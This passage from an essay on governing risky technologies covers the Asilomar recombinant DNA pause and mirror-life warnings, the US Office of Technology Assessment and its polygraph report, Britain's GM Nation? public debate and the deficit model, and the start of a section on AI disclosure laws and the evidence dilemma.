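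Critics think the scientists mainly wanted to avoid legislation. Some did fear it. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, warned at Asilomar that the panel's recommendations might turn into law, and Fredrickson recalls that the lawyers' talks "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". In the following years members of Congress proposed several bills to regulate the research, but none passed, so scientists kept most of the control. However, Lederberg voted against the Asilomar statement, which weakens the critics' case because he was one of the people most worried about legislation. The narrow agenda is better evidence for the critics, because it allowed the scientists to present the question of who should control genetic engineering as a question of laboratory safety.

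Everyone may also have been lucky. Recombinant DNA caused no epidemic, and scientists at a 1977 meeting concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978. But biologists had made the first recombinant bacteria before the pause, when many still sucked up cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged tube. If those bacteria had been dangerous, the 1974 letter might have come too late. Parson counts recombinant DNA among the risks that societies handled fairly well, but he also allows that luck may have played a part.

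Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the absence of disasters or by the benefits of the research, since the participants could know neither in advance. His argument is fair to them, and it applies to the Cambridge board too. The pause seems to me a good decision given what people knew in 1974, though the meeting that ended it was too narrow.

### Mirror life

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, according to Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time the agenda included biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Over the following months the participants published 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of them, rather than trying to agree on a single statement. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*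 (2025) reports an open statement that disputed the meeting's democratic legitimacy and said scientists should not regulate themselves.

MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* notes that the entreaties also addressed mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against making one. Nobody knew how to do so at the time, and the scientists thought it was probably at least a decade away. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself, but stopped.

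They worried that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Sceptics replied that it would starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues answered that some nutrients have no handedness, and that ordinary bacteria can live on them.

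The scientists of 1975 hoped to make their experiments safe with air locks and weakened bacteria. Adamala and colleagues doubted that similar measures would be enough for mirror bacteria, since people make mistakes and a single escape might be irreversible. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders not support attempts. Restraint also means giving up less than it did in 1974, when laboratories were already using recombinant DNA. No company sells mirror bacteria, and few careers depend on making them. In Collingridge's terms, the technology is still easy to change, and some scientists think they can already foresee the harm.

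Deciding how early to stop is harder. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and Adamala and colleagues did not want to ban them. A mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble these proteins inside a cell, could make them much easier to produce, but it would also bring researchers closer to building a mirror bacterium. Some researchers would stop before building the ribosome, while others think this would give up useful medicine to prevent a distant danger. Many of the people best able to judge how much closer the ribosome would bring them work on mirror molecules, so anyone choosing a panel to decide would face much the same difficulty Sullivan faced in 1976.

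## How the US Congress gets its technical knowledge

Members of the US Congress vote on weapons, medicines, power stations and software, though few have worked in any of these fields. The people best able to explain a technology often want something from Congress. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. Others resented depending on the president's experts. In 1972 Congress set up its own source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

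### How the OTA worked

The chair of any congressional committee could ask the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for a study, as could the OTA's own board and director. In practice, a committee's chair and its senior member from the other party usually asked together. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chairmanship alternated between the chambers. OTA staff checked whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan, and the board decided whether to go ahead.

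*The OTA Legacy*, an archive from the time the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed, describes how the office conducted its major studies. For each one, the OTA assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The staff sought a wide range of views and did not try to get the panel to agree. They gathered data with contractors' help, wrote a draft and sent it to outside reviewers. Once the director had approved the report, the board reviewed it and authorised its release. The committee that had requested the report received the full text, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could also read the report.

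The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 200 staff. Two-thirds were researchers, most of whom had PhDs. A full assessment took one to two years. The OTA produced about 750 publications in 23 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, but that number includes background papers and workshop proceedings.

The OTA's reports set out options and their likely effects without recommending one, which left value judgements to elected politicians, as Dahl would have wanted. Richard Sclove, who wrote a study of the OTA for a Washington research centre, objected that analysts make such judgements anyway when they choose which effects to examine, and that an appearance of objectivity hides this.

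### A report on lie detectors

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating during questioning, and an examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. In February 1983 the House Government Operations Committee, led by Jack Brooks, a Democrat, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) whether scientific evidence supported these judgments. The Reagan administration was preparing to test many more federal employees with access to secrets.

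The OTA's panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official and psychologists who disagreed about the test. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) appeared in November, nine months after the request. It concluded that nobody could give a single figure for the polygraph's accuracy, because too much depended on the examiner, the questions and the purpose. The test did better than chance when investigators used it on a few suspects in a particular crime. In ten studies of real cases, examiners identified 86 per cent of guilty people on average, but also judged 19 per cent of innocent people to be lying. The OTA found only four studies relevant to the general screening of employees, and none had checked whether the test worked for the administration's intended purposes.

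The report's *Conclusions* chapter contains another argument against screening, which would hold even if the polygraph were far more accurate. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the test is right 95 per cent of the time. It will probably flag the leaker, but it will also flag 5 per cent of the other 999 employees, or about 50 people. Someone who fails the test therefore has only about a 2 per cent chance of being the leaker. Even a test that was right 99 per cent of the time would flag about ten innocent people for each leaker.

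The report did not end the screening that had prompted it. Brooks had already won an amendment against the Defense Department's draft rules in July 1983, according to his House committee. In 1984, the White House suspended part of its plan. But the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency, which did most of the government's screening, continued it. The Energy Department stopped routine screening only in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007), four years after the National Academy of Sciences raised similar doubts.

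The report had more influence on private employers' use of the test, which Brooks and Horton had not asked about. By 1987 Americans were taking about two million polygraph tests a year, nine in ten of them for private employers. At a Senate hearing that June, *Polygraphs in the Workplace* (1987), Senator Edward Kennedy and several witnesses cited the OTA's findings on screening. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which became law a year later, makes much the same distinction as the report. It forbids most private employers to screen applicants or test workers at random, but lets them request a test when investigating a specific loss. Cross (1989) estimated in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that the law eliminated 85 per cent of the tests then given.

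The OTA deserves only part of the credit. Brooks's committee had already found the science inadequate in 1965 and 1976. Members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills on the subject since 1973, and trade unions and civil liberties groups were campaigning for a ban. Politicians also quoted the report loosely, citing overall accuracy figures that the OTA had refused to give. The Congressional Record's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1987) shows one member telling the House that the OTA had found the tests "no better than 85 percent reliable". Kennedy later said that a quarter of examiners' conclusions were wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Ban on Polygraph Tests for Job Applicants*.

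The law also exempts federal, state and local government. The evidence makes this hard to justify, because screening accuses more innocent people for each culprit when culprits are rarer, and spies are presumably rare in a security agency. In *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the Senate committee that wrote the bill defended the exemption on the grounds that the Constitution already protected public employees and that the agencies never relied on a test result alone. The National Security Agency had also told the OTA that it used the test mainly to prompt admissions, which may work even if the machine cannot detect lies. But the agencies also had influence. According to a memo in the CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), Senate staff were willing to deal with any remaining concerns when the two chambers negotiated the final text.

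### Why Congress closed the OTA

Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 and promised a smaller government. Congress had given the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) $22 million for 1995, its last full year, and later took back $0.7 million. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House's bill to fund Congress, admitted that the OTA had "done a good job" but said two other offices could do the same work: the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), which audits government programmes. Amo Houghton, a Republican on the OTA's board, proposed moving a smaller version with $15 million into the Research Service. The House agreed, but a Senate committee argued that the merger would harm the Research Service, and the final law left it out. The OTA closed on 29 September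 1995.

The OTA had already lost support over complaints that its reports arrived after Congress had made its decisions and that it was biased, especially about President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the shield "both pernicious and distorted", while Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later said the office had simply seen that the shield would not work as claimed. The law gave each party half of the seats on the OTA's board, but Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until January 1995, so Republicans could easily see it as serving Democrats. The office also had few natural defenders, because only 12 of the 535 members of Congress sat on its board.

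Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saved very little money, and Packard's claim that it duplicated work done elsewhere was weak. In the Senate, Daniel Inouye pointed out that the General Accounting Office (GAO) employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. The GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002, seven years after the OTA closed.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could revive the office simply by funding it. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget included no money for it.

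### What took its place

The GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020. In 2019 it set up a larger science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress also has fewer people to absorb expert advice. A 2019 study it ordered found that the number of committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015.

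The TechCongress and Horizon fellowships fill some of the gap by placing technical specialists in congressional offices. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains existing staff in AI policy and helps run a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The companies also offer their own briefings.

In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million. The total covers lobbying on all subjects, but it exceeds the OTA's last annual budget, which was about $45 million in today's dollars. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

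The objection to relying on these sources is that they have a conflict of interest much like the one Bartlett described in 1963. Nvidia, for example, employs many chip experts but also profits from selling chips abroad, so its advice on export rules serves its revenue. Critics say that fellowships, too, often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks fellowships do more good than harm, especially if fellows stay in government, but asks why Congress does not hire such people itself. One reason is that AI companies pay far more. But an adviser to Congress does not have to be a top AI researcher to notice what a company's briefing leaves out.

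Germany's parliament kept its equivalent of the OTA, which a research institute in Karlsruhe has run since 1990. The German office published a study of generative AI within about six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a parliamentary office does not need two years to produce a study.

Britain has put more of its AI expertise under ministers. The government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 and exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could recruit people who might otherwise join AI companies. Its staff test the most capable models, often before release, so the government does not have to take a developer's word for what a model can do. But the government gave the institute no legal power to demand access, so it has depended on companies' cooperation. The institute also serves ministers, who draft most British laws. Members of the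 US Congress write their own laws, and the OTA's founders wanted to be able to challenge the executive's experts.

### What legislators know about AI

There is no good measure of how much American legislators know about AI. In the largest recent survey, the consulting firm Penta Group questioned 2,060 people between February and April 2026. The respondents were federal policymakers, senior staff and what Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) calls "key opinion formers", so the figures do not describe members of Congress alone. About half placed AI among the three subjects most in need of more federal regulation. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, six in ten used AI at least once a day, and 27 per cent said it informed their views on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025.

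These figures measure how much people use AI, which may have little to do with how well they understand it. Someone can ask a chatbot to draft memos every day without knowing how its developer trained or tested it. The survey does show that some policymakers now get part of their information from products they may have to regulate.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices from 44 states replied, or less than 2 per cent. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of almost nine percentage points, and legislators interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The survey, which predates ChatGPT, asked respondents how much they had heard about AI, from "nothing at all" to "a lot", but did not check what they knew. People often misjudge their own knowledge,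 so the answers are a poor substitute for a test.

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of legislators factual questions about AI. Such a survey would be useful, though a low average score would not prove that Congress as a whole was incapable of regulating AI. Members specialise and rely on their staff, so a committee may do well if a few people in the room understand the subject and the others know whom to trust. A good survey would therefore include staff and ask about facts that could change a vote. For example, if a law applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation (a compute threshold), legislators need to know whether a dangerous model could fall below the threshold much more than they need to know how chips do arithmetic.

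### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators can also exercise control without finding problems themselves. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members and their staff routinely inspect a sample of an agency's work by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups rights to information and hearings, and the ability to sue, so that they can check on an agency themselves. Congress steps in when they complain.

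Many scholars had concluded from the lack of patrols that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members sensibly preferred alarms. Patrols take up time with conduct that bothers nobody and can still miss serious violations, whereas alarms direct members to problems voters care about. Members can then take credit for fixing those problems, while others do most of the work of finding them. Nuclear safeguards are patrols in this sense, and the OTA's studies were close to being patrols.

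McCubbins and Schwartz wrote about agencies, but their idea also applies to companies. Robert Abrams, New York's attorney general, told the 1987 polygraph hearing about two women who had worked for a department store for 12½ and 23 years. The store tested them at random, although nothing was missing from their departments, and fired them when they failed. A senator could see that something was wrong without knowing any physiology. The law that followed set up more alarms by requiring employers to post a notice of workers' rights and letting workers sue.

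The complaints could not show which remedy would work. George Darden, a Georgia congressman, wanted to keep the tests and set minimum standards for how examiners carried them out. That would have been reasonable if bad examiners were the whole problem, but the OTA calculated that random screening would accuse many innocent people even if every examiner was excellent. Congress had learned of the problem without technical advice, but needed it to choose between the two proposals.

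Congress can also set a goal and leave the method to others. It did this for car exhaust in the Clean Air Act of 1970, without having to know how to build a catalytic converter. Somebody still has to check the results, so much of the technical work moves to an agency.

Fire alarms, the complaints that alert Congress to a problem, fail when the people harmed do not know it or cannot identify the cause. Leaded petrol slightly lowered children's intelligence, but no affected child could have known to complain to Congress. Fire alarms also fail when the first one comes too late, as it might with stolen plutonium or an escaped mirror bacterium. They can fail, too, when the only people who know of a danger work for the company responsible and fear for their jobs. Complaints reach Congress most easily from groups that can afford lobbyists, so Congress may hear more about a small loss to an industry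 than about a larger loss to the public.

AI can cause harms of all these kinds. An applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved, so in 2019 Illinois required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Applicants can now complain, though they still cannot see how the program treated everyone else. For dangers that only developers can see, some laws now require developers to raise the alarm themselves by reporting serious incidents. Sudden or irreversible harms require patrols by inspectors who understand the systems they are inspecting.

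### Ignorance or interests

Many people who want better AI laws see legislators' ignorance as the main obstacle, with some reason. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says that congressional staff come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". By mid-2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, and probably few of their offices had anyone qualified to assess the bills.

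But many disagreements would remain even with better information. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 51 per cent of Democrats and 18 per cent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For self-driving cars, which were not a partisan issue, the figures were 28 and 31 per cent. Ignorance probably doesn't explain the gap over policing, since the same people showed almost no gap over cars.

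Jacobson and colleagues also traced AI laws through three states. Idaho's legislature voted unanimously in 2019 to make the tools that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial open to the public. The bill at first required evidence that the tools were free from bias, but the sponsor dropped that requirement after some members disputed that bias was a problem. A trade group for bail insurers was central to drafting the bill, and its members stood to lose business if courts released more people without bail. The insurers alerted legislators to a real problem, the secrecy of the tools, but they were also protecting their income.

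In Colorado, ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights and consumer groups took opposing sides on a 2021 bill about insurers' use of AI. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and more Republicans voted for it than for the 2021 bill. Expert evidence may have helped, but the industry was also less united and the bill covered schools as well as the police, and two bills are too few to tell which of these made the difference.

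Technical ignorance seems to matter most once legislators have decided to act, because they can then choose a remedy that doesn't address the problem. Party and interests have more influence than ignorance on whether legislators act and whom they exempt. For example, the security agencies kept their polygraphs even after the OTA had explained the problem with screening to everyone involved.

The two obstacles also reinforce each other. A legislator without independent advice depends more on lobbyists, and most legislators have little to gain from paying for it. Kosar points out that Congress can fund its support agencies at whatever level it likes, and that they cost a tiny fraction of the federal budget. But voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few members are willing to ask for more.

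## Britain's public debate on genetically modified crops

The OTA was set up to advise legislators. In 2002 the British government tried consulting the public before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Scientists make GM crops by inserting genes into a plant's DNA in the laboratory. The crops awaiting a decision in Britain tolerated a weedkiller that kills most other plants, so a farmer could spray a whole field without harming the crop.

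In the mid-1990s British shoppers bought GM tomato purée with little fuss. Opinion turned later in the decade, when American soya arrived as an unlabelled mixture of GM and ordinary beans, and scientists argued in public about the safety of GM potatoes. People had also learned to distrust official reassurance about food after ministers, who had insisted for years that beef was safe, admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease (BSE) had probably spread to humans. From October 1998 European governments approved no new GM crops, and campaigners attacked GM trial fields in Britain.

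In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission (AEBC), an advisory body with members from different sides of the dispute, called for a public debate before any decision. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, agreed and promised a "genuine, balanced discussion". The debate, called GM Nation?, was one of four sources of evidence for the decision, which UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) summarises.

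| Source of evidence | Who produced it | Published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic review | Prime Minister's Strategy Unit | Summer 2003 | Existing GM crops would bring Britain little benefit in the short term, because shoppers and shops did not want them |
| Science review | Panel under the government's chief scientific adviser | July 2003 | Current GM food posed a very low risk to health, and regulators should judge each crop separately |
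| Public debate | Independent steering board | September 2003 | People were uneasy, and few wanted GM crops grown soon |
| Farm-scale trials | Scientists comparing wildlife in GM and ordinary fields | From October 2003 | GM beet and spring oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the ordinary crops, and GM maize was better |

The debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003, so people took part before the trial results came out and had little chance to read either review. Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that the government's advisers called its first offer of £250,000 "derisory". The government later doubled the sum, but Malcolm Grant, who chaired the steering board, still thought the board had run the debate "on empty the whole time". The Open University's *GM* also quotes Michael Meacher, an environment minister until 2003, who believed the government kept the debate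 cheap because it did not want too many people to join in.

### Meetings, forms and small groups

Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the debate's official evaluators, describe its design in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for members of the public who were not involved in the issue. Each group spent about three hours discussing what worried or interested them about GM. The organisers turned the results into a questionnaire with 13 statements to agree or disagree with, one of which was that GM crops would mainly benefit producers.

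The following summer, anyone could attend a meeting. About 1,000 people came to six national meetings. Councils and other large organisations held about 40 more, and local groups held an estimated 600. The organisers put total attendance at about 20,000. About 36,500 people filled in the questionnaire, which was available on paper and online.

People who choose to spend a summer evening discussing GM crops may not be typical, so the board also recruited 77 members of the public into ten "narrow but deep" groups. They came from a broad cross-section of the population, and the organisers excluded anyone already much involved in the controversy. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members filled in the questionnaire at both meetings. Between meetings, they researched the subject themselves and kept diaries of what they read and whom they talked to.

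### What people said

Of those who returned the questionnaire, 54 per cent never wanted to see GM crops grown in the United Kingdom. Another 18 per cent would accept them only if there was no risk that they would contaminate other crops, and 2 per cent would accept them in any circumstances. Only 8 per cent were happy to eat GM food. The steering board's analysis, reproduced in GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), also shows that 93 per cent thought the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest, and that 87 per cent had no confidence that it was carefully regulated.

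A spokesman for the biotechnology companies replied that "public meetings do not equal public opinion". Observers had counted five opponents at the meetings for every supporter or neutral person, according to GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (2003). South-west England, with 8 per cent of the population, sent in 22 per cent of the forms. But there was little sign of an organised campaign to fill them in. The board checked the written comments on 200 forms and found only three with identical text. Of all respondents, 69 per cent had never been to a meeting about GM before the debate.

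The evaluators commissioned a survey straight after the debate to find out how typical its answers were. The polling company MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people in their homes. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent were in favour and 39 per cent were neither. The survey reused statements from the debate's questionnaire, so the two groups' answers can be compared. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 85 per cent of the public thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, close to the 93 per cent in the debate. But 56 per cent of the public thought GM crops could benefit developing countries, compared with 13 per cent in the debate.

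### How the small groups changed their minds

At their first meeting, most of the 77 people in the small groups were unsure what to think and said they knew little about GM. Two weeks later, they were more willing to accept that it could bring medical benefits and help developing countries. But they were more worried about all the risks people commonly associate with it, and more convinced that nobody knew enough about its long-term effects on health. They wanted a delay and more tests, while many people at the open meetings wanted a permanent ban. The board concluded that the more people engage with GM, the harder their attitudes become.

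That is a lot to conclude from 77 people. Even if the board had chosen them at random, any percentage would have a margin of error of about 11 points. No comparison group answered the questionnaire twice without studying the subject, so the change could have come from the discussions or from that month's news. Most members relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties. The board did not test what members had learned, so we know how their opinions changed when they looked into GM, but not whether they understood it better.

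The board found the same pattern in the questionnaires, where the people least involved in the debate were the least hostile. But this could equally mean that opponents had more reason to get involved, and nearly three-quarters of respondents said the debate had not changed their views at all. The researchers Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected in a letter to *Nature* that the small groups could not show that the wider public shared the activists' attitudes. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the organisers replied by playing down the claim of shared attitudes and stressing the groups' value for tracking how opinions develop.

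### The evaluators' verdict

Rowe and colleagues judged the debate by several standards, including whether the participants were representative, whether they had enough time and information, and whether the results affected policy. It failed on all three, although people enjoyed the national meetings and generally thought the organisers ran them fairly. The board had also been slow to settle what the debate was for. The evaluators received the board's list of objectives only after the first workshop had met, and some objectives, such as being "innovative", were impossible to measure. There was no money for an evaluation, so the board did not pay the evaluators. A House of Commons committee called the debate an opportunity missed. It blamed the government's limits on time and money for the failure to reach many people who did not already have a view.

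Letting members of the public choose the questions was better than leaving it to officials. But fewer than 200 people chose them. The other 36,500 participants could answer two questions in their own words, but could mostly only agree or disagree with the rest. The government had also assigned the science and the economics to separate panels. If someone at a meeting asked whether British farmers needed these crops, that question had been given to the Strategy Unit, and the meeting had no economist's answer to discuss.

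### The decision of 2004

Beckett announced the decision to Parliament on 9 March 2004. Britain would oppose the commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the European Union if farmers managed them as in the trials. It would agree in principle to the GM maize on two conditions (Hansard, 2004). Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials or in some other way that did no environmental harm, and the companies would have to monitor how weedkiller use changed on ordinary maize. The second condition addressed a weakness in the trials, which had compared the GM maize with ordinary maize treated with atrazine. The EU was phasing out this weedkiller, which was so harsh on wild plants that almost any alternative would look good beside it.

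John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored it. Beckett replied that the AEBC had meant it as a way to explore people's concerns and questions, never as a referendum. This was true, and Grant had said the same while touring the country to recruit participants. But he had also asked for and got a promise that ministers would take the results into account.

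Researchers disagree about whether the debate influenced the government's policy. Rowe and colleagues saw no clear sign that it had. Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, thinks it helped turn the government away from the course it had first preferred. The decision supports Rowe and colleagues' view, because it followed the trials crop by crop, whereas the debate's main findings did not distinguish between maize and beet. The debate may have had more effect on Beckett's planned rules for keeping GM and ordinary crops apart, and on her proposal that the GM industry should pay any compensation to other farmers. But the AEBC had separately recommended rules and compensation four months earlier.

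Even ministers who wanted to follow public opinion could have done little, because European law then allowed a country to ban an approved crop only if new scientific information showed a risk to health or the environment. As van Zwanenberg explains, regulators could not consider broader objections, such as the Italian parliament's worry about depending on multinational companies. In 2015 the EU began to let governments refuse GM crops for other reasons. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland refused them, but England did not.

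The maize never reached British farms. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* reported that Bayer, the company behind it, gave up within weeks. Bayer said the conditions made the maize uneconomic. The government closed the AEBC in 2005 because there was no immediate prospect of anyone growing GM crops. Twenty years after the debate, British farmers were still not growing any commercially.

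### The deficit model

Many scientists and officials thought the public opposed GM crops because it did not understand them. Critics call this the deficit model. On this view, people who know more about a technology support it more, so teaching opponents the facts would win them over.

Its best-known critic is Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached their hills in 1986. The government banned the sale of contaminated sheep and said the restrictions would last three weeks, but on some farms they lasted until 2012. The scientists had based their forecast on how radioactive caesium behaves in clay, but the hills were mostly peat, where grass keeps taking it up. When the scientists fenced sheep into small plots for an experiment, farmers warned that hill sheep would not thrive in pens, and the scientists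 later abandoned the experiment. The farmers knew less physics than the scientists but more about sheep and hills. They became sceptical because they had watched the experts make mistakes and had borne the consequences.

Wynne also argued that experts often misread what people object to. *Final Report of the PABE research project* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) drew on focus groups in five European countries. Participants asked questions that a better knowledge of genetics would not answer: why anyone needed GM crops, who would profit, and who would take responsibility if something went wrong.

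Governments can also disagree about what counts as harm even when they know the facts, as Britain, Denmark and Austria did in the 1990s. Britain approved a weedkiller-tolerant oilseed rape, and Denmark and Austria objected that farmers might end up using more weedkiller. British regulators had considered this possibility but classed it as a matter of crop management, not environmental harm. Van Zwanenberg notes that Denmark was trying to keep farm chemicals out of the groundwater its people drink.

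### What knowledge does to attitudes

Wynne showed that opposition need not come from ignorance, but not how often it does. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), by Nick Allum and colleagues, combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries that tested people's knowledge of scientific facts and asked about their attitudes to science. People who knew more tended to view science more favourably, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as age and education, but the correlation was only about 0.08.

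A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means one can be predicted exactly from the other. A correlation of 0.08 means differences in knowledge account for less than 1 per cent of the differences in attitude (0.08² = 0.0064). If both follow a normal distribution, a person with above-average knowledge has about a 52.5 per cent chance of an above-average attitude to science, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The first claim of the deficit model is therefore true but of little use for predicting a person's attitude. The relationship also varied more between fields of science than between countries, so the average may not hold for GM food.

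Philip Fernbach and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, France and Germany for *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019). Participants said how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it, then answered true-or-false questions about science, including genetics. People who opposed GM food more strongly tended to score lower on the questions but rate their own understanding higher. The researchers found a similar pattern for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

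These results support the deficit model more than one would expect from Wynne's argument, at least for the strongest opponents. They are also a reason for caution about GM Nation?, where the people who felt most involved were the most opposed, and nobody checked what they knew. But the surveys cannot show that ignorance caused the opposition. Someone who distrusts food companies may oppose GM food for that reason and have no interest in learning genetics. The quiz also did not cover who owns the seeds or how well regulators do their job, which many of the debate's participants cared about.

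An experiment has tested the second claim, that teaching changes minds. For *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (2019), Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues taught American students the basic science of genetic modification over five weeks. The students came to see GM food as less dangerous and became more willing to eat it, whereas the small groups in Britain had grown more worried after two weeks of looking into the subject. One likely reason is that the students learned how the technique works, while the British groups read newspapers, websites and campaign material about who was promoting it and what might go wrong. Lessons in genetics can reduce fears based on mistakes about genetics, but they give people no new reason to trust a company or want its product. In a review of the research, Rowe and Watermeyer found that expecting to benefit is a consistently strong factor in whether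 people accept GM food, but the crops on offer in 2003 mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

### A hearing, and a boycott

GM Nation? let the public voice its views, but participants could not set the government's goal or choose between policies, so by Chin and colleagues' definition they had no control over the decision. They did not get much information either. They had asked for a body of facts that all sides accepted, but nobody could supply one in six weeks. The government learned from the debate what worried people, though it learned more accurately how many were worried from the survey of 1,363 people.

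Even so, 77 per cent of people in the same survey said that debates like this would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies (Pidgeon, 2004). But in another survey, cited by Taylor-Gooby, about 70 per cent thought that the government did not listen to the results of public consultations.

The public had more power as shoppers. By 2004 the members of the British Retail Consortium, the shops' trade association, had stopped using GM ingredients in their own-brand foods, and the Strategy Unit expected this decision to limit any profit from growing GM crops. Shoppers could refuse GM products without understanding genetics, as long as the products were labelled. From April 2004 European law required labels on all food made from GM crops, though not on meat or milk from animals that had eaten them.

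England has since stopped requiring labels on many gene-edited foods. Gene editing usually changes a plant's own DNA instead of adding genes from another species. In a 2021 government consultation, nearly nine in ten of the individuals who replied wanted to keep regulating gene-edited organisms as GM. Because they had chosen to reply, they may have been no more typical of the public than the participants of 2003. The government went ahead, and under the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, a gene-edited plant is exempt from the GM rules if traditional breeding could have produced the same changes. Since November 2025, companies have been able to apply to sell these plants and food made from them in England. The developer must notify the government, and the food must be authorised and entered in a public register. Shoppers who want to avoid gene-edited food can buy organic, because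 organic rules still forbid gene editing.

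## AI disclosure rules in the European Union and California

Regulators get most of their information about an AI model's dangers from its developer, which may test the model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. They have nothing as simple to go by as the label on GM food. In 2024 and 2025, the European Union, California and New York passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to disclose more.

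### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, much as Collingridge worried that technologies could become entrenched. A government that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

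The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 scientists and other experts, described the same dilemma in a preliminary report that July. It found that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Drugs and aircraft go through rigorous independent assessment. The panel wrote that without an equivalent for AI, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

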